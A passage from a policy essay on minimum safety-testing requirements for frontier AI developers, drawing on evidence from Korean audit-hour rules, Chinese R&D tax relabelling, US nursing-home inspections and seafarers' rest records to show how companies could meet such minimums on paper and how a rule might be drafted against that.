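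Even among the 952, the increase in audit hours explains less than a tenth of the improvement, if Kim and Jeong's estimate is right. Hours rose by an average of 14 per cent, which at their estimated rate would reduce discretionary accruals by about 0.006 of assets. The average reduction in this group was 0.085.

The Korean Accounting Association found that discretionary accruals tended to be lower where audits were longer, and that this relationship became stronger after 2019, but it did not claim that the standard had caused the improvement. Asia Business Daily reported that the review, which the Financial Services Commission had commissioned, found no clear improvement in audit quality. *표준감사시간제도 도입과 개선방안에 관한 연구*, which combined audit data with interviews of practitioners, concluded that quality had improved little while hours and fees had risen sharply.

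Evidence from elsewhere more strongly supports long audits in general. 蟹江, 金 and colleagues (2025), in *「日本の監査実務の質を確保・向上させる新たな方法の探求の研究に関する共同研究」成果報告書*, used data from Japan's institute of accountants and found that longer audits tended to be better and that unusually cheap ones were worse. In Greece, according to a 2008 study that Kim and Jeong cite, companies whose auditors worked fewer hours were more likely to inflate their profits. But in these cases the auditors mostly decided where extra time was worthwhile. Auditors may find more in an hour they add because something looks wrong than in an hour they add to reach a standard.

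### Who worked the hours, and when

Nursing homes often met their minimums with less qualified staff, but Korean auditors did not do so in Kim and Jeong's group of 952 companies. Directors' share of hours rose by 1.2 percentage points, and registered accountants' share rose by 1.8 points. However, extra hours did no more good where senior staff's share had increased than where it had not.

Kim and Jeong think inexperience may be the reason. Audit firms suddenly needed more people, so they may have brought in accountants who had the right rank but little recent practice in auditing, because they had been doing other work or had left the profession. Kim and Jeong therefore recommend that experience as an accountant alone should not count as audit experience. Kim and Lee (2019), in *The Effect of KICPA Audit Proficiency on Discretionary Accruals*, noted that how to allow for auditors' proficiency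 was already a problem when the system began. The tester qualifications in the European AI code leave a similar gap.

The timing of the work seems to have mattered more. Korean auditors review accounts during the year and do the final audit in a busy period after it ends. Kim and Jeong found a clear link between extra hours and improvement only where the reviews during the year made up a larger share of total hours. Elsewhere the link was weaker and not statistically significant. Other research also finds that auditors do worse work under heavy year-end pressure. Kim and Jeong's results suggest that 4,000 hours of safety testing spread over a model's development could achieve more than the same hours in the last few weeks before release, but their selection of companies makes the results uncertain.

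### Did more hours find more faults?

A more direct measure is how often companies correct accounts they have already published. Yoon and Chung (2025) studied these corrections, called restatements, in *Regulatory reinforcement, audit effort, and market perceptions of restatements*, using 12,970 annual observations of listed companies from 2016 to 2022. Restatements increased after the reform, and Yoon and Chung calculate that longer audits account for 44.4 per cent of the increase.

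That percentage is less exact than it looks. When Yoon and Chung used total audit fees in place of hours, fees accounted for 90.8 per cent, and in a third calculation fees per hour accounted for 40.3 per cent. These figures overlap, so they cannot all describe separate causes. Yoon and Chung also studied the reform as a whole, not the standard hours alone. Still, their results fit the explanation that auditors looked harder and found more old mistakes.

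Their results also suggest that bringing in a new auditor helps. They scored restatements by severity, and the average score was 0.065 higher after the reform and 0.070 higher in an auditor's first year with a client. Some companies may have changed auditors because their accounts already had problems, but a new auditor may also notice errors that the previous one had accepted for years. For AI, a new external evaluator might likewise find problems that the usual testers would miss even with many more hours.

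Restatements, like recorded bedsores in California's hospitals, can rise simply because checking improved. Investors appear to have recognised this. Before the reform, a restatement weakened the relationship between a company's reported earnings and its share value. After the reform, this effect was smaller, especially where auditors had put in more effort. So investors may learn not to punish a company merely because its checkers found errors, which would be useful if AI developers had to publish the faults their testers find.

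The Korean Accounting Association counted cases in which auditors' corrections changed a company's net income by more than 5 per cent before its accounts were published. Longer audits were more likely to produce such a correction, but this relationship weakened after 2019. The association took this as a sign that extra hours were bringing smaller gains in quality.

Another possible explanation is that companies prepared better drafts, because the reform also strengthened the requirement for them to submit their accounts before the audit. Auditors would then find fewer errors per hour because fewer remained. A regulator that saw the same pattern in AI testing would not know whether the testers had run out of ideas or the models had become safer.

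### Matching the hours to the task

Korea's formula is designed to make the required hours grow with the job. A single minimum for every company would have been too low for an industrial group with 50 subsidiaries and too high for a small manufacturer. But even with 11 categories of company and many adjustments, 최 and colleagues found that the formula only partly matched the hours auditors actually worked. Large and listed companies needed more hours than it prescribed, and some of the adjustments had no statistically significant relationship with actual hours.

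According to the earlier study based on practitioner interviews, the formula also applied some additions twice and had no factors that reduced the hours. Without reductions, a company has little reward for making its accounts easier to check. Jeong Do-jin, a business professor at Chung-Ang University, told Asia Business Daily that a guaranteed minimum also removes auditors' incentive to compete on quality. He wanted the system to have an expiry date.

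Correcting the formula is hard too. 최 and colleagues recalculated the standard from the hours auditors had actually worked, so if most auditors spend too little time on a certain industry, the new standard will be too low as well. An AI regulator would have the same problem and far less data. Korea could draw on thousands of audits a year of companies whose assets and subsidiaries are easy to count, but there are only a few frontier models and no agreed measure of how much there is to test in each.

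### The 5-5-7 rule

Korea's financial regulator used a much simpler formula for computer security. Under the "5-5-7" rule, at least 5 per cent of a financial firm's employees had to work in information technology (IT), at least 5 per cent of those IT staff had to work in security, and security had to receive at least 7 per cent of the IT budget. The rule had an expiry date and lapsed at the start of 2020.

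The rule set security staff as a share of IT staff, and IT staff as a share of all employees, so the minimum for security was small. A bank with 10,000 employees needed 500 IT staff, of whom only 25 had to work in security, or one employee in 400. The minimum rose with the size of the bank, but not with how many systems it had to defend or how often hackers attacked them. Asia Business Daily's *Card Companies' Hacking Responses Surge 1,554%... Budget Sees Only Modest Increase* (2025) reported that eight card companies' responses to hacking rose more than sixteenfold in five years, while the related budget rose by 22 per cent.

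Lotte Card, one of the eight, suffered a breach in August 2025 that exposed the data of about 3 million customers. The news site Bizhankook reported that security's share of the company's IT budget had fallen from 14.2 per cent in 2020 to 9 per cent in 2025. That was still above the old minimum of 7 per cent, so restoring the old budget rule would not have obliged Lotte Card to reverse the cut.

Security budgets can also go unspent. 황 (2026) reported in *은행들 “사이버 위협 대응” 말뿐… 예산만 배정, 집행은 뒷전* that security budgets at eight Korean banks rose 21 per cent, from 328 billion won in 2023 to 398 billion in 2025. But the share the banks spent fell from 74.5 to 69.0 per cent, so spending rose by only about 12 per cent. Hana Bank spent its whole budget and Woori Bank 53.8 per cent. The banks said long projects had pushed some spending into the following year. That is plausible, but a rule requiring a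 minimum share of the budget for security would count the money whether or not they spent it.

Headcount can be just as misleading. Woori Bank's dedicated security staff rose from 74 to 101 in a year, the most among five big banks, according to 아시아투데이's *해킹 위협 속 망분리 규제 완화…은행권, 핵심 과제 된 ‘보안’*. The bank attributed the rise to operations staff moving in from an affiliate, Woori FIS. The move may have improved coordination, but it did not give the group as a whole 27 more security workers. A staffing rule needs to specify whether it counts staff at the company, its affiliates or the whole group.

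Security's share of IT investment also changes when the total changes. KB Kookmin Bank's security share rose in its 2026 plans partly because total IT investment fell by about 30 billion won, while security investment rose by nearly 1 billion won.

### What came after the breaches

The Lotte Card breach prompted a bill in November 2025 but did not bring back the 5-5-7 rule. The bill would make financial firms disclose information about their security, give security chiefs more power and introduce fines of up to 3 per cent of revenue for data leaks. 세계일보's *해킹 예상됐는데… 보안강화법 10개월째 국회 표류* reported that the parliamentary subcommittee had still not discussed it by October 2026. Financial firms remained exempt from the security disclosures that are compulsory for some other companies. *탈탈 털려야 보인다… 금융사 보안의 민낯* (김, 2026) criticises this because customers could not easily compare the firms' staff and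 spending.

A much larger wave of attacks followed, with 37 financial firms reporting 40 breaches between 30 September and 3 November 2026. Many of the attackers got in through neglected peripheral systems, such as those for staff or loan agents. The Financial Services Commission responded with a plan to inspect about 580 firms and require more frequent security checks. The plan, as 김 describes it in *AI 공격은 AI로 방어"…금융위, 망분리 규제 전면해제 TF 이달 가동*, sets no minimum share for staff or spending.

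Under draft rules published in November, firms with at least 2 trillion won in assets and 300 employees must check their systems for weaknesses twice a year instead of once. According to *대형 금융사 보안 취약 점검 연 2회 확대⋯이달부터 조기 시행* (도, 2026), the old rules did not clearly define which systems the check covered, so firms concentrated on the core ones and sometimes left out the peripheral ones. More frequent checks alone would still have missed weaknesses in the omitted systems, so the draft also extends the check to every system connected, directly or indirectly, to a firm's electronic financial infrastructure.

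The commission had already relaxed its network rules in the summer so that firms could use AI for security. Many firms then ran AI tools over their own source code and found weak access controls and other flaws that they had overlooked. These findings support more checking, but the firms had changed how they checked, and the work may have taken few staff hours.

Firms are now increasing their security budgets without a required minimum. Shinhan Bank has set aside 115 billion won for security in 2027, about two and a half times its 2025 budget. It may have trouble spending the money well, because banks and regulators are competing for the same experienced people, according to 전 in *금융권 해킹에 보안인력 확보 '비상'…금융권, 전문인력 확보 경쟁 심화*. The Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects the firms, has only 21 on-site IT inspectors for about 580 firms, or about one for every 28.

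## How can a company meet the rule without testing more?

A company can meet a minimum safety testing requirement without testing more by changing what it counts. Some ways of inflating the count are fraud, because the company knowingly gives the regulator false information. Others are creative compliance, where the company reports only true statements and meets the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. A regulator can punish fraud under the existing rule, but it can usually stop creative compliance only by changing the rule.

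### A count of 200 testers

Suppose a law requires a frontier developer to have at least 150 full-time equivalents in safety testing, and a developer reports 200. An auditor checks the list name by name and finds that 60 of the people moderate user content, reviewing what customers do with models already on sale and blocking abuse. Twenty entries are duplicates, mostly contractors listed both under their own names and by their agency. Another 40 people are testers but spend half their time on product work.

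| What the auditor finds | Entries | Full-time equivalents to subtract | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own figure | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Content moderators | 60 | 60 | 140 |
| Duplicate entries | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Testers who spend half their time on product work | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The reported staff would supply 400,000 hours of testing a year if each spent 2,000 hours on it. They actually supply 200,000, which puts the developer a third below the legal minimum.

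The duplicates look most like fraud, although a careless personnel department could produce them by mistake. The half-time testers make the report false if the law counts full-time equivalents, but if it counts "employees engaged in safety testing", the developer can truthfully count all 40. Under that wording, even 40 engineers who each test for one hour a week would count as 40 testers, although their combined hours equal those of one full-time tester.

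The moderators account for the largest deduction, and the developer would be hardest to prosecute for counting them. Their work protects people, and an honest manager might well call it safety work. But it doesn't reveal what an unreleased model can do, so it isn't what the legislators meant by safety testing. Unless the law defines the term, the developer has a reasonable argument for counting all 60.

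Counting contractors can also inflate the total across an industry, even when each company's own list is accurate. If an external evaluator with 30 staff works for three developers in the same year, each may report 30 outside testers, and the regulator would count 90 people instead of 30. In a milder real example, Woori Bank transferred security staff from an affiliate, which raised the bank's headcount but not the group's.

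The auditor's total still doesn't show whether the law increased testing. If the developer already had 100 full-time equivalents before the law, it has added nothing. If it had 60, it has increased its real testing by two-thirds, even though its report was inflated. Any study of evasion therefore has to measure how much of the reported testing is real and how much of that was added after the law.

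### Relabelling existing work

The best measurement of relabelling comes from corporate tax in China, where a government programme, InnoCom, cut the tax rate of firms that spent enough on research and development (R&D). From 2008 a qualifying firm paid 15 per cent instead of the standard 25. A large firm had to spend at least 3 per cent of its sales on R&D, a medium-sized one 4 per cent and a small one 6 per cent. The benefit was all or nothing, so a large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan could get the full 10-point tax cut by raising its reported R&D from 29 million yuan to 30 million.

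Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms clustered just above the R&D threshold for their own size group, and only there. This showed that they were responding to the programme, but they could have reached the threshold either by doing more research or by relabelling other costs as research.

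Chinese firms record R&D as part of their administrative expenses, alongside items such as office equipment, business travel and administrators' salaries. This helped to separate real increases in R&D from relabelled spending. If a firm reaches the threshold by calling some of its travel bills research, its reported R&D rises and its other administrative expenses fall. Those other expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. Among large firms, the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

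Firms on either side of a threshold may differ in other ways, so the drop alone doesn't measure relabelling. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm decides whether to join the programme, how much real research to do and how much to relabel, and fitted it to the data on large firms. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of the R&D that participating firms reported. The share ranged from 4.3 per cent at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3 per cent at the ninetieth. Real research also increased, by 16.4 per cent at the median participating firm.

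These are estimates from a model, and part of the drop in other expenses may have an innocent explanation. A firm with a new reason to track its research costs may find some that it had wrongly filed under administration. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that a quarter of the drop was genuine, and most of their results barely changed.

Relabelling was probably more common than invention because China's value-added tax system gives officials copies of the invoices between a firm and its suppliers. A made-up purchase of laboratory equipment would have no matching sale, but moving a real salary from one heading to another would not create a mismatch. An AI regulator would have a similar problem, because payroll records could prove that a company employed and paid an engineer but would not show what she worked on.

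The programme also required at least 30 per cent of a firm's workers to have a college degree and at least 10 per cent to work on R&D. Chen and colleagues note that tax officials found it hard to verify who did what in a firm, though the researchers didn't measure how many firms misreported their staff. A minimum share of safety testers would depend on the same kind of check.

In the model, firms with the fewest good opportunities for real research relabelled the most. A developer whose testers had run out of ideas would be in the same situation, because more testing would cost money and find little, while relabelling existing work as safety testing would cost almost nothing unless someone noticed.

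US health insurers have a similar incentive. Federal law requires them to spend at least 80 per cent of their premium income on medical care and on improving its quality, or 85 per cent for large employers' plans, and to pay rebates if they spend less. An insurer just below the threshold can avoid paying a rebate by classifying a data system or a telephone advice service as quality improvement instead of administration. Some of these classifications are correct, because a nurse who telephones patients after an operation may well prevent complications. The existence of this incentive doesn't show how often insurers misclassify costs, but any rule that sets a minimum for one category of spending and lets companies classify their own costs creates the same incentive.

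### Why AI safety work is easy to relabel

Much AI safety work is also product work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it more useful to paying customers. An engineer who spends 100 hours on this can truthfully record them as safety or as product development. The computing power used for the training could also count towards a pledge like OpenAI's 20 per cent.

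Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure the overlap. They use the title word for presenting work that does nothing particular for safety, such as a general improvement in a model's abilities, as safety research. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. They combined the scores into a single measure of general capability, weighted to capture as much as possible of the difference between models. It captured 70.8 per cent.
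3. They ranked the models by this measure and by their scores on a safety benchmark (a standard test), and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, and zero means no relationship.

Two of the benchmarks test alignment, which roughly means how well a model does what people want. MT-Bench uses another AI model to grade 80 conversations. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correlation with general capability was 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so MT-Bench tracked general capability more closely than those tests tracked each other on average.

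Both benchmarks had similar correlations with the amount of computation used in training (79.8 and 61.5 per cent), so a company could expect a better alignment score simply from training a larger model. Ren and colleagues also describe an argument that "alignment" in practice means business alignment, because companies largely train for preferences about tasks such as completing code, summarising documents and editing text. They distrust such arguments when they are untested, but their results for these two benchmarks support this one.

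The study is weaker evidence about testing for severe dangers, since someone checking whether a model could help make a pathogen wouldn't use MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena. The correlations also compare finished models rather than the work of the people who built them, so they can't show what share of a safety team's hours goes on product improvement. And a test that overlaps with capability can still be useful, because general capability is relevant to danger. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands.

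The AI Futures Project's plan accounts for the overlap between safety and capability work by starting with a small safety share. A rule that counts only testing has less of this overlap than one that counts safety research in general, because it excludes training models. But testing also overlaps with product work. A developer preparing to advertise a new model will measure how well it writes software, which also helps show whether it could carry out a cyberattack. If the company would have needed 1,500 of the required 4,000 hours for marketing anyway, it can honestly count them, and the rule adds at most 2,500 hours.

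### Hours that last as long as the inspection

A company can also do real work only when it expects an inspection. The US government requires nearly every nursing home to be inspected about once a year. The visits are officially unannounced, but the average interval is 390 days and a home can often guess when the next one is due.

*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) uses daily payroll data from more than 15,000 nursing homes between 2017 and 2019 to compare each home's staffing around inspections with its normal level for the time of year and day of the week. On the day before an inspection ended, nurses worked 8.0 per cent more hours than usual, aides 3.4 per cent more and all staff together 5.9 per cent more. The day after the inspection, hours were back to normal or slightly below. The extra nurses and aides were almost all existing employees working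 extra shifts, not temporary staff.

The increase added very little care overall. At its peak it was 5.9 per cent, or 23.6 hours a day, so a typical home's staff worked about 400 hours a day, or 156,000 hours between one inspection and the next. The rise began about ten days before the end of the inspection. Even 11 days at that peak would have added only 260 hours, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. An inspector who took those days as typical would have thought the home had about 6 per cent more staff than it usually had.

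None of this is fraud, because the extra staff really were there. A weekly minimum for AI testing hours would be hard to game this way if the regulator saw every week's records. But if officials judged staffing from an annual visit, a developer could lend its testing team 50 product engineers for a fortnight.

Homes also reduced the number of residents, which raises the ratio of staff to residents. New admissions fell by 9 per cent at the peak. The number of residents who left and came back within two weeks rose by 4.3 per cent, and nearly all of the increase came from residents who went to hospital and returned to the same home. Chen and Dillender think some of these transfers may have been unnecessary. They also consider an innocent explanation for the fall in admissions, which is that a home busy with inspectors has less time to take in new residents.

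If a rule required a minimum number of testing hours for each new model, an AI developer could reduce the number of models that count as new. It could call a new model an update to an old one, or save up several improvements for a single release. Total testing would fall, while the hours per model stayed above the minimum.

Although homes changed their staffing for inspections, the inspections still distinguished good homes from bad ones. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived nearer to a highly rated home with those nearer to a poorly rated one, because healthier people might choose better homes. Going to a highly rated home reduced the risk of death within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or 5.2 per cent of the average risk. The relationship was stronger among homes that changed their staffing less for the inspection.

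Staffing levels recorded during an inspection can help a family choose between two nursing homes, but they are much less useful to a regulator enforcing a fixed minimum. If every home adds the same number of staff for the visit, the best-staffed home still ranks first, but a home that is normally below the minimum can pass. Chen and Dillender's paper has not yet been peer reviewed, although an earlier analysis of the same kind of payroll data found a similar rise and fall in staffing around inspections.

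### Cheaper testers

Nursing homes changed both the number and the mix of staff for inspections. The share of hours worked by nurses rather than aides rose during the visit and then fell back, as did registered nurses' share of all nursing hours. The shares probably fell back because of cost. Chen and Dillender quote official median hourly wages of $41.40 for a registered nurse, $28.70 for a practical nurse and $18.40 for an aide. If a rule counts every hour equally, a home saves $23 each time it fills an hour with an aide instead of a registered nurse. The studies of state minimums found that homes complied largely by hiring the cheaper grades of staff.

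The gap in AI could be wider. A specialist who understands both virology and machine learning might cost $250 an hour, while a company can hire people online for perhaps $25 an hour to type hostile questions into a chatbot. At these invented rates, 4,000 hours of testing would cost $1 million with specialists or $100,000 with the online testers. The cheaper testers can still be useful, because a large and varied group may find weaknesses that a few experts would miss. But they are very unlikely to notice when an answer about culturing a virus gets the one crucial detail right.

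This is lawful unless the rule sets qualifications. Even then, a developer could hire people with biology doctorates who had never tested a model, much as Korean audit firms may have brought in accountants with little recent practice.

### False and padded hours

A company can report hours that nobody worked. The most often quoted evidence that nursing homes did this comes from a change in how the US government collected their staffing figures. Homes used to report their own figures, covering a short period around the annual inspection, and officials rarely audited them. Since 2016 the government has collected daily figures linked to payroll.

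In a 2019 study in *Health Affairs*, Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski compared the two sets of figures for 15,399 homes. McKnight's reported that 70 per cent of the homes had claimed more staff under the old system than the payroll data showed, with the largest difference at for-profit homes. KFF Health News found a similar proportion among more than 14,000 homes, with staffing 12 per cent lower on average under the new method.

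Some of the 70 per cent of homes may have reported honestly, because the old reports covered the days around an inspection, when staffing really was higher. In a statement from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Grabowski attributed the gap both to self-reporting and to this temporary increase. The two systems also had different rules for recording hours, and Medicare discouraged comparing their figures. Payroll reports must leave out a 30-minute meal break, and industry groups complained that they can also miss the hours that salaried staff work beyond 40 a week.

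A rough calculation shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose a home's payroll data show 100 hours on a normal day. If its staff work eight-hour shifts and the old report included their half-hour breaks, that report would have shown 107 hours for the same day. Chen and Dillender's figures imply that nurses and aides together worked about 5 per cent more at the peak of an inspection, which would raise the reported total to 112. The payroll figure is about 11 per cent below that, close to the 12 per cent gap, even though the home in this example made up no hours. The calculation probably exaggerates, because it applies the peak increase to the whole reporting period and assumes that every home counted every break. Still, the comparison is much better evidence that unaudited reports overstate normal staffing than that homes made up staff.

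Evidence of deliberate falsification is stronger in shipping. International rules set minimum hours of rest for ships' crews, who must record their hours of work and rest. The temptation there is to hide work, whereas an AI developer would want to exaggerate it. In both cases, the people who keep the records know what the inspector hopes to see.

Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying an inconvenient truth*, analysed 6,304 replies to an online survey of seafarers from 113 countries. They asked about "adjustment" of records, which they chose as a more neutral word than "falsification" for intentionally concealing a breach of the rules. Of those who replied, 31.6 per cent said they never adjusted their records. The Mission to Seafarers' *An inconvenient truth on working hours* reports, from the same survey, that 64.3 per cent adjusted their records when they exceeded the limits.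 Breaches were frequent, with 88.3 per cent of seafarers exceeding the limits at least once a month and 16.5 per cent doing so more than ten times.

Seafarers chose whether to answer the survey, so angry crew members may have been more likely to reply. Officers were heavily overrepresented, and a charity linked to the transport workers' unions paid for the research, though Bhatia and colleagues say it did not interfere. But people also tend to understate their own misconduct, even in an anonymous survey. Other studies found the same practice, though not necessarily to the same extent. In *Ship first*, an interview study of 20 seafarers, almost all had adjusted their records. Nautilus Federation (2020) described an earlier study from the same university, in which more than 85 per cent of the participants who were not seafarers knew of malpractice in recording hours.

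Four in five seafarers said they adjusted their records to avoid trouble at an inspection, 75.0 per cent to avoid problems with their own company and 31.1 per cent for money. Only half reported breaches to the company, and the company responded by providing more crew in just 22.4 per cent of cases. Most seafarers (87.6 per cent) said the underlying cause was that ships had too few people for the work. The rule on rest did not change that, so crews adjusted their records to show compliance.

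The same could happen in an AI company without an order from the top. A tester might have a manager who needs her timesheet to show 40 hours of testing a week but keeps giving her urgent product work. She could test for 25 hours and write down 40, because an honest entry would cause trouble for both of them. The company's executives could then sign a false report in good faith. A law that punished only deliberate deception by executives might not cover her false entry.

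A company can also pad its total with real hours that add little or no testing. Testers can repeat a test they know the model will pass, write a longer report than anyone needs, or sit in meetings about testing. If the rule is vague about automated tests, a company might record a 12-hour overnight run as 12 hours of labour. It could also count paid breaks, unless the rule specifies hours worked. A regulator would find padding very hard to punish as fraud, because slow work and thorough work look the same on a timesheet.

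The seafarers' survey counts the people who altered records, not the hours they altered, so we can't use it to work out how much rest sailors actually got. A sailor who moves 30 minutes from one day to another counts the same as one who invents a whole night's sleep.

### Cutting the work that does not count

A company can meet the minimum with qualified people and accurate timesheets, but make room for the extra testing by cutting other safety work. To free up resources for 4,000 hours of testing, a developer might shrink the team that watches for misuse after release, or stop rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The regulator would see more testing and might not learn of the cuts for years. The developer would have broken no law unless another rule protected that work.

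Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem in theory. Chen and Dillender cite a 2012 study by Lu, which found that nursing homes could raise quality in the areas the public scrutinised while possibly neglecting unreported ones. Lu's finding fits the earlier one that homes subject to minimum nursing hours cut staff who don't give direct care.

However, attention to one task doesn't always damage the rest. Chen and Dillender also examined what happened after inspectors cited homes for 14 kinds of failing. Some citations led to lasting improvements in the cited area, and they found little sign of any effect, good or bad, on other aspects of care. Citations with vaguer criteria and smaller fines achieved little even in the cited area. A home can often correct a specific failing without many extra staff, so these results may not apply to a rule that makes a company find thousands of labour hours.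 The risk of cuts elsewhere is likely to grow with the size of the requirement.

### How much real testing would survive?

Only the Chinese study gives a usable estimate of both real and relabelled effort, and it supports two very different predictions for AI. In the earlier worked example, the company would choose 1,386 hours of testing without a law, and the law required 9,210. If the company relabelled 24.2 per cent of the required hours, the Chinese average, its testers would work about 6,980 hours and miss a dangerous flaw 3 per cent of the time. That is worse than the 1 per cent the legislators wanted but far better than the 50 per cent without a law.

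The law would achieve almost nothing if the company instead increased its real work by 16.4 per cent, like the median Chinese firm. The company would test for about 1,610 hours, relabel the other 7,600 and miss the flaw 45 per cent of the time.

The two predictions differ because Chinese firms were much closer to their target. Suppose a large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan reported exactly the required 30 million in R&D and matched both of Chen and colleagues' figures. About 22.7 million of that would be real, compared with 19.5 million if the firm had stayed out of the programme. Less than a third of the reported increase would therefore be real, even though three-quarters of the total reported spending would be. This firm had to raise its figure by about half, whereas the AI company in the example would have to raise its hours more than sixfold.

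Chen and colleagues' model is somewhat reassuring, because the expected cost of relabelling rises steeply with the share a firm relabels. A firm can easily pass off a few travel bills as research, but a company that relabelled more than 80 per cent of its testing hours would struggle to pass a serious audit. So the second prediction is too pessimistic if the regulator has competent auditors.

Other differences suggest that relabelling would be more common in AI. The Chinese programme was voluntary, and between half and two-thirds of the large firms that might have qualified stayed out. Many presumably would have had to relabel a great deal, or found the other conditions too burdensome. A compulsory minimum would cover companies like these. Chinese firms also benefited from doing real research, since doubling it raised their productivity by an estimated 9 per cent. An AI developer benefits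 less from extra safety testing, which mostly protects other people, so it has less reason to do the work when a false label would satisfy the rule.

A heavier fine for missing a testing minimum could increase both the real testing companies do and the relabelled share of what they report, unless the penalty for relabelling, or the chance of being caught, rose with it. When Chen and colleagues simulated a more generous tax cut, firms did more real research but also relabelled a larger share of what they reported. With the threshold at 6 per cent of sales, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent added almost ten percentage points to the relabelled share.

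## How could a rule be written so that it is hard to satisfy on paper?

Companies evade minimums by exploiting what the rule leaves open, such as which work counts, who may do it, or when anyone checks. Careful wording can close many of these gaps, but most fixes have drawbacks.

### A standard or a number

A law could require developers to test "adequately", much as the European code does, or it could set a figure for staff or hours. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats these approaches as two ends of a spectrum. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better and suit cases where the regulator isn't sure which behaviour would serve its purpose, but they cost more to enforce.

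For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. More requirements would probably become specific rules over time. This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. It also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Finally, it assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, but are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

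A minimum-hours rule fits these assumptions better than many rules would. One of the paper's examples of a specific rule is a duty to follow a set evaluation protocol, which would be out of date once testers found a better one. A minimum-hours rule lets testers choose their method, so the immaturity of testing is a weaker objection to it. The last assumption is also doubtful for safety testing, because a regulator needs experts who can dispute the company's account to judge whether an evaluation was good enough, whereas an ordinary auditor can count hours.

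A good draft would therefore require testing that is both adequate for the model's risks and at least a set number of hours long. The number belongs in regulations, which an agency can revise without a new law, but the law should expressly allow the agency to set one. Otherwise, a court might strike the number down, as two US courts did with the federal nursing home staffing minimum. The drawback is that companies may treat meeting the minimum as proof that their testing is adequate. The law can state that it is not proof, which would help a regulator in court but might not change how managers set their budgets.

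### Seven principles written for the opposite incentive

Hours of human work are the best main unit, because they are close to what the law is meant to secure and payroll records can partly confirm them. But testers can do little without enough computing power to run their tests, so the law also needs a way to count that. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) offers the most detailed proposal for such counting, with seven principles for adding up the money and computing power behind a model.

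They wrote the principles for laws that apply only above a certain cost or amount of computation, where a developer gains by reporting less. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model but left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model it had used to train V3. Under a testing floor, a developer gains by reporting more instead.

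| Principle | Purpose under a threshold | Effect under a testing floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count everything the project used | Developers can't leave out data preparation or abandoned versions | Developers could add work barely related to testing, so the law needs a short, closed list |
| 2. Leave out free, open resources made by others | Developers needn't trace costs they can't know | Developers can't claim the work behind a public test |
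| 3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | The law doesn't discourage safety work | The exemption becomes the starting point for what counts |
| 4. Allow reasonable estimates | Developers can fill gaps in their data | Developers would estimate generously, so only recorded hours should count |
| 5. Require itemised, auditable reports | Auditors can find omissions | Auditors can find duplicates and relabelled work |
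| 6. Set separate thresholds for cost and computing power | Crossing either one brings a model under the law | A company must meet both minimums |
| 7. Update thresholds and standards regularly | The law keeps up with technology | The same |

The sixth principle shows how a small change in wording can matter. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can trade money for computing power, since data written by people is expensive but needs no computation, while machine-generated data is cheap but needs a lot. A threshold law should therefore apply to a model that exceeds either limit. A floor should require companies to meet both minimums, because they would choose the cheaper one if either were enough.

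The third principle transfers well because developers have a reason to exaggerate how much of their work is pure risk reduction under both kinds of rule. That classification could help them stay below a spending threshold or reach a testing floor. Casper and colleagues would exempt an activity only if it doesn't also make the model more capable, and would require a rigorous justification that an auditor can check. Their examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Only the last is safety testing, so a testing floor needs a narrower definition.

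The closed list could cover designing a test for a named danger, running it, analysing the results, and testing again after a fix. Including design and analysis makes companies less likely to neglect them, and the law could require a dated document for each, such as a test script or an annotated transcript. Testers may then write some of these documents mainly for the auditor. A strict version of the "only to reduce risk" condition would also exclude useful tests that overlap with product work, such as tests of a model's hacking skills.

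The fifth principle, on itemised reports, needs a large addition to cover labour. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development, so their reports would contain no hours. Under a minimum testing rule, each entry would have to give the person, date, hours, model version, danger tested for and result. Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer is useful as it stands, because it can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. A similar definition would let a regulator see when a company had borrowed testers from an affiliate instead of adding any.

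If the floor is a share of spending, a developer can meet it on paper by inflating the testing figure or shrinking the total. Suppose a developer must spend 5 per cent of its research budget on testing but spends only $40 million out of $1 billion, or 4 per cent. It can reach 5 per cent by relabelling $10 million of other research as testing or by leaving $200 million of other research out of the total. The regulator would have to check both figures, which is a good reason to prefer a fixed number of hours.

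### Who does the testing, and how much each model needs

A law could close the gap in the European code's list of qualifications by requiring experience of testing AI models for danger, perhaps for at least a year. But if every tester needed a year's experience, newcomers could never get it. Requiring experienced testers for only half the hours would leave room for trainees and for large groups of cheaper testers. At the earlier illustrative rates of $250 and $25 an hour, 4,000 hours would cost $550,000, compared with $100,000 if the company could use only cheap testers. Some experienced testers will still be bad at the job, and there may be too few good ones for every developer to comply at once.

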